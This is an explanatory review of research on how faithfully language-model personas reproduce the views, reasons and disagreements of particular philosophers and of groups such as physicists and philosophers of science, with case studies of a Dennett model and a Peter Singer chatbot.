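# How faithfully language models simulate moral philosophers, clergy and laypeople

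## What it means to simulate a moral deliberator, and how fidelity is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces a likely continuation of the text a user gives it. If the user tells it to answer as a particular character, or persona, such as "a Catholic priest" or the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, the continuation changes to suit. Some researchers use a persona's moral judgments, and the reasons it gives for them, in place of those of a real person or group. A persona used this way is a simulated deliberator, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the person or group it stands for.

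Suppose a user gives a model the same dilemma three times, asking for the answer of a moral philosopher, then a rabbi, then a bus driver. A man promised his dying brother that he would keep a debt secret from the brother's wife, and now she asks him about it. The philosopher discusses the limits of promises, the rabbi cites the Talmud, and the driver mentions what his own wife would say, but all three advise telling her. Philosophers, rabbis and bus drivers may actually agree about such cases. Or the model may have a generic voice, the manner and moral outlook it shows without a persona, and have used it all three times with different details. To settle this, someone has to find out what real philosophers, rabbis and bus drivers think, because a closer reading of the three answers won't show which explanation is right.

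One motive for building simulated deliberators is that people disagree about which values an AI system should act on, and asking them is slow and expensive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a proposal for an automated "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates stakeholders with different values who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follows the outcome. A forum post, *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, has models speak for liberals, environmentalists and other groups in a debate over an AI's constitution. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that the attraction for public policy is a cheap preview of which arguments will come up and where disagreement will persist. The choice of personas can matter a good deal. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates on the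 same facts, each with a panel of six personas. One panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other replaced them with a rule-based Kantian and a legal adviser. The four personas on both panels ended with different positions in the two debates. If including a Kantian can change the positions others reach, it matters whether the simulated Kantian argues as Kantians do.

### Four ways to build a persona

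The simplest method is to give the model a one-line label, such as "you are a Korean citizen". The model fills in the rest from the associations those words have in its training text.

A detailed profile gives a model more information. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned each real survey respondent's answers into a short first-person backstory, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican" and others giving race, sex, income and age. They then had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continue the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the words so far, so changing the backstory changes which answers are likely.

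Profiles need not describe real people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sorted profiles into four types by how much of the content a model had written. The first type contains only census facts: age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model adds measurable attributes such as income and occupation, and in the third it adds subjective ones such as political affiliation. The fourth is a free-form portrait. Their example is an invented 27-year-old data analyst who works in Manhattan, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when concentrating. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated opinions drifted from real ones, until in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election every American state voted Democratic.

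Adding detail to a persona does not necessarily add information about people. Jang and colleagues tested this on newer models by comparing Korean personas with national surveys on eight policy questions. With no persona, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol differed from the public's by an average of 41 percentage points. The gap was 39 points with the label "Korean citizen", 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with a full narrative profile. The narrative still changed answers to individual questions, sometimes drastically. On a question about climate technology, 51% of real respondents chose one of the two positions, compared with 100% of the model's answers with no persona, 76% with demographics and 12% with the full profile.

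Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen texts or answers, which changes the model itself instead of its instructions. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Dennett. This method suits people who have published a great deal, which excludes most laypeople, and it can draw only on what the person chose to write about.

Researchers can interview people who have not published. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting from prompts such as "Tell me the story of your life". They put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the model's instructions and told it to imitate the speaker. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question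 in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

These methods have different targets. Writings and interviews come from an individual, who can check the result. A label such as "a rabbi" doesn't identify a particular person, and since rabbis disagree, a single answer from the persona can hardly be right or wrong. But researchers can check whether many such answers, each from a different persona, are distributed like the answers of many rabbis. They call a set of answers produced this way and used in place of a survey of people a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues claim only this group-level fidelity for their method, and say that it does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

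### Five respects in which a simulation can be faithful

"Faithful" is too vague to measure until one says in what respect. Five are useful here.

- **Style**: the simulation sounds like the person, in vocabulary, tone and manner of arguing.
- **Verdict**: it reaches the judgment that the person reaches.
- **Reasons**: it reaches that judgment because of the considerations that move the person.
- **Spread of views**: the members of a simulated group differ from one another as much as the members of the real group do.
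- **Links between views**: holding one view goes with holding another to the same degree as it does among real people. Physicalist philosophers, for example, tend towards atheism.

The list does not include how much readers like the moral advice, because advice can be excellent and still be nothing like what the simulated person would have said.

The members of a deliberating panel must also respond to each other. Jang and colleagues tested this by running the same agents in a debate and in a "sealed monologue", where each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Many agents changed their minds during the debates, but in five of the six models the groups reached nearly the same final positions in the sealed monologues, so a lively transcript is weak evidence that the agents persuaded each other.

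The best-known standard for silicon samples is algorithmic fidelity, Argyle and colleagues' term for the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They proposed four minimum criteria. Instead of setting numerical thresholds, they asked for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

Their "Social Science Turing Test" measures fidelity of style by requiring that generated responses be indistinguishable from parallel human texts. They collected four-word lists describing Democrats and Republicans, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and asked 2,873 judges which ones people had written. The judges identified 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists as human.

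"Backward Continuity" requires that a reader be able to infer key facts about the persona from its answer. The clues can lie in style or in verdict, since a reader may recognise a rabbi by his phrasing or by his opinion. Judges correctly guessed the writer's political side for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance would give 33%. A stereotyped simulation passes this test more easily than an accurate one, because stereotyping here means letting one label settle an answer more firmly than it does among real people, which makes the label easier to infer.

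"Forward Continuity" requires that the answer follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content. Form and tone are matters of style, while content includes the verdict. But many answers follow naturally from a description of a person without being the answer that person would give.

"Pattern Correspondence" requires a model's answers to show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data, so it concerns the links between views. To test it, Argyle and colleagues computed Cramér's V, a standard measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, for pairs of items in an American election survey. On average, the values for GPT-3 and for people differed by only 0.026.

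There is no separate criterion for reasons or for spread. A simulation can reproduce the correlations between answers and still get their spread wrong. If every persona's answers move halfway towards the group's average, the correlations stay the same but the variance falls to a quarter of its original value. Shi and Haupt (2026) therefore test variance and correlation separately in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*.

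### Why a matching verdict does not show matching reasons

In the case of the widow and the debt, the philosopher might say she should be told because she has a right to know about money she may owe. The bus driver might say she should be told because these things always come out in the end, and she had better hear it from family. If we change the case so that the secret can never come out, the driver loses his reason and should change his verdict, but the philosopher should not. A simulation that had copied only their original verdicts could get this right only by luck.

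Research on the moral abilities of models has mostly focused on their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test these abilities. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference answer. In 33 papers the researchers asked the model for a justification, and in 27 they assessed how good the reasoning was, nearly always by having people rate it. None tested whether the model had based its verdict on the justification it gave. Snoswell and colleagues argue that this omission matters because a justification is useful only if it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as binding in similar cases, since otherwise we can't learn from it how the agent would judge those cases.

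Some evidence suggests that models' stated reasons are loose in this way. MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, summarises work by Samway and colleagues on 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which one must choose whom a runaway trolley will kill. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. The overview also covers work by Nunes and colleagues, who compared the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments of concrete cases. The values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the results show how a simulation could give the right verdict and a plausible reason, then fail on the next question.

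The survey by Snoswell and colleagues concerns models' moral competence rather than their fidelity. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes moral competence as the ability to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and to act within them. A faithful simulation of someone who reasons badly should also reason badly, so a high competence score may even count against it. Fidelity is in one way easier to test than competence. Snoswell and colleagues object to marking moral answers against a "ground truth" because reasonable people disagree on most hard moral questions. That objection doesn't apply to a simulation of a particular person, because its answers can be compared with that person's own answers, whether or not those were right.

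### Ten philosophers and ten personas

A simulated group can look accurate but be very different from the real one. In a small example, five of ten philosophers accept a thesis, which counts as 1, and five reject it, which counts as 0. The mean is 0.5. Each answer lies 0.5 from the mean, so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25. A model then answers as each of the ten philosophers. The table compares the philosophers' answers with three possible results from the model.

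| Group | Answers | Mean | Variance | Individuals matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | five 1, five 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Personas all undecided | ten 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Personas split, sides swapped | five 0, five 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 10 |
| Personas all accept | ten 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 10 |

The undecided personas reproduce the mean exactly, so they would look successful in a report that gave only averages. But the philosophers flatly disagree, while these personas all give the same undecided answer. This is an extreme case of persona collapse, the tendency of different personas to give nearly the same answers. The personas with their sides swapped have the right mean and variance but are wrong about every philosopher. The personas who all accept match individuals best, although they show no disagreement.

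With a second thesis, fidelity also depends on how the views are linked. Suppose the same five philosophers accept both theses and the other five reject both, so the two views have a correlation of 1. If five of the ten personas accept each thesis but only three accept both, every mean and variance is still correct, but the personas don't form the same two camps and the correlation is only 0.2.

### How well people match themselves

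A simulation of an individual can fairly be expected to match that person's answers only as often as the person would repeat them if asked again later. This rate is called test-retest reliability. It is below 100 per cent because people misread questions, change their minds, or had no firm view to begin with.

Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. A simulation therefore has only about 20 percentage points in which to improve on the most common answer by using information about the particular person.

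Some researchers divide the simulation's score by the retest score, which they treat as a ceiling. Park and colleagues' interview-based personas matched 69.4% of answers, which is 87% of the ceiling. Such figures are easily mistaken for raw rates of agreement. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the widely repeated figure of 85%, from an earlier analysis of the same participants, was also a share of people's own consistency. A ceiling measured for one group or set of questions also can't be assumed to hold for another. Philosophers may or may not be steadier about free will than the public is about government spending, and researchers would have to retest the philosophers to find out.

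People's own consistency is a fair ceiling, but not a strict mathematical limit. Suppose ten people are so torn over a question that each would accept six times out of ten. If asked twice, each would give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Ten personas that always accept would match 60% of the people's answers, which exceeds that consistency even though the personas' answers have zero variance.

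## One philosopher: the model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was a philosopher of mind who published a great deal, much of it for general readers. In 2022, a group of philosophers fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works with his permission and help. They had already tried the same thing with Immanuel Kant. Anna Strasser, a member of the group, pointed out in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that the advantage of using Dennett was that they could ask him what he thought of the answers.

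The result is dated, since GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, but it is still used. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models across the sciences and humanities, gives Dennett as its example of a philosopher whose texts a model can match.

### How the test worked

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) trained GPT-3 on Dennett's writings, using 15 books and 269 articles for the final version. As they describe in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, they removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, cut the remaining text into pieces of up to about 750 words, and trained the model to produce the pieces from an empty prompt. They gave the model no instruction about Dennett's views and did not mark whether a passage stated his own position or summarized someone else's. They foresaw that the model might attribute to him views he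 had only been discussing.

To test the model, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*) asked Dennett ten questions on topics such as consciousness, God, free will and animal pain, and he wrote a short paragraph in reply to each. They then gave the model the same questions as an interviewer's, added Dennett's name and a colon, and let it continue the text.

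Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022) gives the rules for screening the continuations. If Dennett's reply was 60 words long, for example, the researchers cut the model's text at the first full stop after word 55. They threw out any text that ended too soon or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which excluded about a third of the outputs. The first four to pass became the alternatives to Dennett's answer, and the researchers made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that punctuation would not reveal which answer was his. Schwitzgebel later found that three of the forty answers had the wrong length, but dropping those three questions would not have changed the results materially. The rules slightly favoured the model by removing some of its visible mistakes, but the researchers did not select its best answers.

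*GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports two checks on whether the model passed by repeating Dennett's books, and they show that it was clearly composing new sentences. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found a 5% overlap between the answers and other texts, which is normal for original work, and flagged nothing as similar to the training texts. A direct search found only five runs of seven or more words that also occur in the training texts, all of them book titles or stock phrases. One reader of the post asked how much Dennett's own answers overlapped with his earlier writing, which would have been a useful comparison.

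### How the readers did

Participants saw the five answers to each question in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. The 25 experts were people Dennett or Strasser had approached because they knew Dennett's work. The blog readers came from Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and more than half of them had a graduate degree in philosophy. The remaining participants were college graduates from an online research platform. They learned only that a well-known philosopher had written one of the answers, and they got five questions instead of ten.

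| Readers | Number | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 48% |
| Online participants | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 24% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. No expert got all ten, and only one got nine.

These figures make the model look better than it was, because each question included four of its answers and only one of Dennett's. The experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time and each of the model's about 12% of the time on average (the remaining 49% divided by four). If their relative preference between two answers doesn't depend on the other options, they would have picked Dennett's answer over a single model answer about 80% of the time (51 out of 51 + 12). They also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, on a scale from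 1 to 5. Dennett's answers averaged 3.5, while the model's averaged 2.3, closer to "a little like" Dennett than to "somewhat like" him.

### The answers that fooled the experts

On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. The harder question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose an answer in which the model wrote that some robots already have beliefs and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT.

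Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, explains that the experts had good grounds for their mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was known for the view that for something to have beliefs is just for people to be able to predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. On this view a chess computer has beliefs, because the best way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to save the queen. Dennett was also fond of citing Brooks. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his writings from that period were a small part of the training texts.

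The model's greatest success in the quiz was an answer that contradicted the verdict Dennett had just given. Schwitzgebel considers the model's answer arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own. Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did regard chess computers as agents of a very limited sort. A model trained on a whole career is meant to capture something like an average of the person's views over time, which may differ from the person's current views.

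The other question was whether human beings have free will. Eleven experts chose the model's answer that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained, which is a standard opening for philosophers of Dennett's school. Dennett's own answer was that anyone who asks the question is already weighing reasons, that this is a kind of freedom they would hate to lose, and that without it "We'd have to institutionalize you." Of the readers who commented on the results, one thought this joke was a machine going off topic, while another, who had never heard of Dennett, thought a human had written it. A third answer in the set said that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, so anyone who knew it came out in 2003 could rule that answer out.

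Dennett told Vice that most of the model's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views and arguments plainly wrong, and that a few of the best were things he would "sign on to without further ado". He didn't say how many answers were of each kind.

### What a wrong guess establishes

When an expert mistakes the model's paragraph for Dennett's, the paragraph resembles his writing closely enough to pass in a single reading. Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine or person and tries to tell which it is. He had no doubt that the experts would have identified the model if they could have questioned it.

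In 2025, Schwitzgebel thought the model had captured the content of Dennett's writing better than the style, and that it lacked his wit. The quiz can't show whether he was right, because a reader may reject an answer for its content or its style and the score is the same. The experts passed over Dennett's answer about robots because of what it asserted, but one blog reader improved after noticing that the real Dennett called people he knew by their first names, a clue unrelated to philosophy.

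Comparing the model's answers with each other gives better evidence about positions. In the set on robots, one answer says that building a robot with beliefs would be very difficult and that the speaker doesn't know of anyone working on it, while another says that such robots exist. Answers in the pilot study also conflict. Strasser and colleagues asked the model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point that Dennett would probably have started with, that "phenomenal consciousness" is a misleading concept even when applied to people. A reader who sees only one of the four answers may well take it for Dennett's position, even though the model had no settled position.

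The quiz also provides little evidence about moral judgment. Neither Dennett nor the model had to decide a dilemma, vary the facts of a case, or say what would change their minds. Dennett accepted the verdicts in some of the model's answers, but we can only guess whether the model would have reached his verdict on a new moral question.

Better imitation of style makes this kind of test less informative. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the newer model GPT-4o, fine-tuned on individual authors, with models given only instructions and examples. The correlation between expert readers' ratings of quality and stylistic fidelity was 0.64 with prompting alone and 0.39 after fine-tuning. The study's explanation is that prompted models kept clichés and other telltale habits that lowered both ratings, and that fine-tuning removed them. In an interview in the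 University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers expects the imitation of voice to carry over to other kinds of writing, because voice shows up quickly, but expects consistency over a whole book to be harder. That work concerned literary prose, but a philosopher's positions also have to be consistent over hundreds of pages, and a short paragraph leaves little room for inconsistencies to appear.

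### A stronger test

The test needs a living philosopher and questions that neither the philosopher's writings nor the model's other training texts answer. Someone other than the philosopher should write the questions, preferably after the model's training has ended. The philosopher answers first, in private, and records a verdict, the reasons for it and the facts that would change it. The model then answers each question several times, so the researchers can see whether it has a stable position.

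Next, an editor rewrites all the answers in the same plain prose so that style doesn't affect the comparison. The philosopher reads them without knowing their origin and gives each one two marks, one for whether the position is right and one for whether they would make that argument. Strasser and colleagues had planned to have Dennett rate the model's outputs alongside independent experts, which would have been closer to this test. His remarks to Vice were too general to replace those ratings.

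The model's marks mean little without something to compare them with. The first comparison is with the same model given no information about the philosopher, since it may agree with the philosopher on many questions anyway. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of simulated survey respondents, found that models given information about individuals captured them "only minimally better than empty personas". The second is with a human expert on the philosopher, who answers as the philosopher would. The third is with the philosopher's own answers to the same questions some months later, which set the highest mark the model could fairly be expected to reach.

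Ten questions would be too few. If a model gets the position right 70% of the time, the standard error on ten questions is about 14 percentage points, so luck could easily raise or lower its score by that much. On a hundred questions, the standard error is under 5 points. Pairs of cases, like the two versions of the widow and the debt, would also test whether the model gets the philosopher's reasons right. For example, if the philosopher would allow an experiment that exposes people to a disgusting smell because they can easily walk away, the second case could describe the same experiment in a locked room.

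Dennett died in April 2024, so he can no longer take part. No published study appears to have run a similar test on a living philosopher with a newer model. According to *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for simulations of individuals, earlier research often focused narrowly on imitating style. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma has built a replica of Schwitzgebel called e-Schwitz, and argues that the more faithful such replicas are to the existing texts, the less able they are to say anything new. Schwitzgebel's account of it includes no scores. GPT-4 has also written advice after seeing one sample of the newspaper ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah's writing, but readers in that study judged the quality of the advice rather than its resemblance to his.

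### Peter Singer and his chatbot

The closest case is a chatbot of the moral philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness and suffering they produce. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot, Peter Singer AI, with Singer's cooperation and released it to the public in 2024. Software searches a library of Singer's writings and interviews for relevant passages and gives them to a general model without fine-tuning, along with instructions about how to behave.

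Singer's first complaint was about style. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose (2025) quotes him as saying that an early version's answers were accurate about his views, but that he writes more directly and never uses the word "delves". Ghose then added rules about wording. A list of approved words is easy to supply, but a published conversation shows that other differences were harder to remove.

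In Ghose, Häyry and Singer (2025), *Sentience and Beyond*, the philosopher Matti Häyry, who knows Singer, interviews the chatbot and then asks Singer to comment. Häyry begins with *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that meets some criteria for being able to feel. He asks whether scientists should stop experimenting on it "in the name of precaution". Echoing his wording, the chatbot recommends ethical scrutiny under the precautionary principle. When Häyry restates the principle in a stricter form, which puts the burden of proof on the scientists, the chatbot replies that he has understood it correctly.

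Singer found nothing "really wrong" in the conversation and noted that the chatbot came back to a utilitarian answer. But the principle puzzled him. He explained that for a utilitarian it has no independent authority and is only a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster. So the chatbot reached an acceptable verdict partly for a reason that Singer rejects. He would also have said more firmly that an animal with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain.

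The larger difference was that the chatbot did not raise objections Singer would have raised. Häyry said he was a negative utilitarian, someone who prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Singer would have objected that, taken strictly, this view forbids giving one person a pinprick to make billions of people much happier. The chatbot called Häyry's perspective thoughtful and asked what practical steps he would suggest. Ghose had told it to be friendly at all times, so some of this mildness was a design choice. It is still a serious fault in a simulated deliberator, because a panel that includes Singer needs his objections.

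Nigel Warburton, another philosopher who has talked with Singer, thought the chatbot was a poor likeness. In his *Everyday Philosophy* column, he complains that it switched between speaking as Singer and speaking about him, and that it was more hectoring than Singer himself and kept steering the conversation towards veganism. This is compatible with what Häyry and Singer noticed, because a chatbot can keep returning to the same subject without ever contradicting anyone.

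This is much weaker evidence than the stronger test would give. Singer read only one conversation, knew which side was the machine, and did not score it. He had also helped to make the chatbot. Even so, he could identify which reason was not his. Guesses about Dennett's paragraphs could not have shown this, however many were right or wrong.

Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, asks whether the chatbot might be right about where Singer's published work leads, and Singer wrong. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replies that he can always say his past writings were mistaken and give his reasons, and that others are then free to prefer the chatbot's answer. The same disagreement arises over Dennett and the robots. A test could allow for it by scoring each answer twice, once against what the philosopher thinks now and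 once against what independent experts take the published work to imply.

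## Physicists and philosophers of science: averages match, spread does not

Testing whether simulated experts disagree with one another as much as real experts do requires a group of people who have all answered the same questions, rather than a single philosopher, and a persona for each of them. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) built such a group from a survey about the philosophy of science. The subject isn't ethics, but a simulated moral panel would use the same method. They concluded that personas might replace human participants in such surveys, while Shi and Haupt drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar data on 277 philosophers.

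### The survey and the personas

Scientific realism is the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, and that the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons, exist independently of us. Its main rival, instrumentalism, is the view that theories are only tools for classifying and predicting what we observe.

In *Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism*, Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber (2024) asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Fourteen of the statements lean towards realism (for example, "Electrons exist"), eight lean towards instrumentalism, and most of the others are compatible with both.

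Pizzochero and Dellaferrera wrote a prompt for each of the 535 participants and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. A physicist's prompt gives the person's field, years in research, and whether their work is theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The survey's instructions follow, with a request for 30 numbers in a single line. OpenAI released the model before the survey came out, so its training text can't have included the results.

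### How close the averages are

For each statement, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera compared the people's average answer with the personas'. The gap averaged 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For each group, it was under 5 points on ten of the 30 statements, and for physicists it was 0.3 points on "Electrons exist". The physicists' largest gap, 24.6 points, was on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order. The philosophers' largest, 21.4 points, was on a statement of structural realism, the view that theories capture the mathematical structure of the world but not what it is made of. Other models did no better on the physicists, with average gaps of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

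Even a poor guess at a large group's average answer won't miss by much, because such averages seldom lie near the ends of a scale. A gap of 8 or 9 points on a 100-point scale is therefore less impressive than it sounds. We can use the averages that Henne and colleagues published to calculate how some cruder substitutes would have done.

| Substitute for the real group | Average gap, physicists | Average gap, philosophers |
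|---|---|---|
| 50 for every statement | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| 70 for realist statements, 30 for instrumentalist, 50 for the rest | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo personas | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| The other real group | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A second sample of the same group (estimate) | about 2 | about 3 |

The calculated gaps for philosophers and the gaps between the two real groups cover 29 statements because Henne and colleagues give no philosophers' average for the remaining one. The estimates in the last row assume people's answers are spread evenly over the scale.

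The rule in the second row uses three arbitrary numbers and considers only which side a statement favours, yet it comes within 0.2 points of the philosopher personas. The physicist personas beat the rule by 3 points, so the model contributed something there. However, the real physicists' averages are a better estimate of the real philosophers' averages than the philosopher personas' averages are.

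Gaps of about this size also appear outside philosophy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found an average gap of 8.6 points between GPT-4.1's answers and people's on 133 questions from 18 unrelated studies.

### Missing disagreement

People's answers had a larger standard deviation than the personas' answers, by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. If people's answers were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 29, and the personas' answers would have varied only about half as much.

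The distributions also differ in shape. On most statements, the personas' answers form a bell curve. People's answers are either spread fairly evenly or, about twice as often, clustered towards one end.

Physicists disagreed about the instrumentalist claim that physical theories are instruments and do not reveal hidden aspects of nature. Their average answer of 46.3 looks like indifference, but when Henne and colleagues sorted them into five groups with similar answers, the group averages ranged from 18 to 78.5. Personas who all answered about 46 would match the overall average but miss both extremes.

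Pizzochero and Dellaferrera report these differences but put more weight on the overlap between the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages. They infer that a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart. Overlap is weak evidence, because the range widens as people disagree more, which makes it easier to fall inside. Someone who answered 50 to everything would also fall inside it on most statements. A judge who saw the full distributions could tell the populations apart by the hump.

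### Are the personas more coherent?

The personas were less realist than the people and, by the study's measure, more coherent. To measure coherence, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used the 22 statements that favour realism or instrumentalism, reversing the scores on the instrumentalist statements so that a high number always means realism. They calculated the standard deviation of each respondent's 22 answers, then subtracted each group's average from 50, the largest possible standard deviation. The personas scored 7.7 points higher than the physicists and 5.0 higher than the philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera write that if coherence is a measure of philosophical strength, one might "provocatively suggest" that machines are better philosophers than humans.

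A respondent who answers 50 to every statement gets the maximum coherence score, even though Henne and colleagues treated such answer sheets as obviously invalid and removed them. The score therefore can't distinguish a consistent view from mild answers. For example, if a physicist's answers have a standard deviation of 24, the coherence score is 26. Halving the distance of every answer from 50 raises the score to 38, although the physicist still leans the same way on every statement.

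Mild answers may also explain much of the personas' weaker realism. On a scale where 100 is complete realism, the physicists averaged 68.9 and the philosophers 64.5, while their personas averaged about 61 and 59, which is about 60% as far from the midpoint. But mildness can't be the whole explanation. On the statement about general relativity, the physicists averaged 37.4 and their personas differed from them by 24.6 points, so the personas averaged either 62 or about 13. Milder answers alone would have put them between 37.4 and 50.

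Personas' views may still be more tightly connected than people's. Researchers can check this with correlations between answers, which mildness alone doesn't affect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires about work. The typical model's answers varied about half as much as people's, and its answers to questions about traits that are distinct in people were too strongly correlated. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) also used correlations to compare 28 models with the American public on 52 attitudes. The same calculation for the physicists and philosophers would show whether their personas have more tightly connected views than they do.

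### Could personas replace the participants?

One way to judge this is to ask whether the personas would have led Henne and colleagues to the same findings.

The survey found that physicists are slightly more realist than philosophers of science. The personas got the order right, but the difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, about half the real one. The personas' realism scores were also off by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. Both errors are larger than the real difference between the groups, so without the human data nobody could have known whether to trust the simulated difference.

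The physicists also didn't share a single outlook. One of the five groups agreed on average with almost everything, even statements that Henne and colleagues had considered contradictory. Of its 65 members, 23 agreed both that electrons exist independently of our theories and that it makes no sense to ask whether they do. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera did not look for such groups among the personas, but the narrow spread of the personas' answers makes it doubtful that they would have found the same ones.

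The survey also found that physicists with more years in research tend to be more realist, though the correlation is weak. It found no link between realism and a physicist's field, or between realism and doing experimental or applied work. Most kinds of physicist hardly differ in their answers. On "Electrons exist", for example, experimentalists averaged 85.8 and theorists 85. This makes it less encouraging that the gap between people and personas was similar for every kind of physicist, never more than 2.5 points above the overall 8.4, because the same result would appear if the model had ignored the profiles. The gap was among the largest for physicists with more than ten years' experience, and experience is the only attribute in the profile linked to realism.

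Using simulated experts to explore a topic and generate hypotheses is more modest and easier to defend. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found only weak agreement between simulated and real security experts, and recommended simulations for these purposes. Researchers could use personas in the same way on a draft philosophy questionnaire before sending it to people.

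### What the prompt gave away

The philosophers' personas had an advantage over the physicists' because their prompts summarized the views that the questionnaire would measure. The example prompt identifies the persona as a philosopher of science and then adds, "Your position in the debate on scientific realism is structural realism." Henne and colleagues had asked each philosopher to choose from a list of ten positions or name another, and the philosophers chose two on average. The questionnaire collected no other background information from philosophers, so the prompts described them only by profession and position.

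This makes some of the statements very easy. One is close to a textbook definition of structural realism, and others describe instrumentalism, pluralism and perspectivism, which were also on the list. Among real philosophers, the declared position is also a good guide to the other answers. Henne and colleagues matched each philosopher to the group of physicists with the most similar answers. Of the 41 philosophers matched to the most realist group, 34 had declared themselves scientific realists. A simple table of typical answers for each position could therefore do much of what a persona does.

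The more likely explanation for the matching averages is that the model's ordinary answers to these statements are roughly as realist as the average expert's, whatever the persona. The positions declared in the philosopher personas could also account for the philosophers' entire match, but two results suggest they weren't needed. The three-number rule, which uses no information about anyone's position, did almost as well as the philosopher personas. The physicist personas had no such information either and came equally close to the people they represented.

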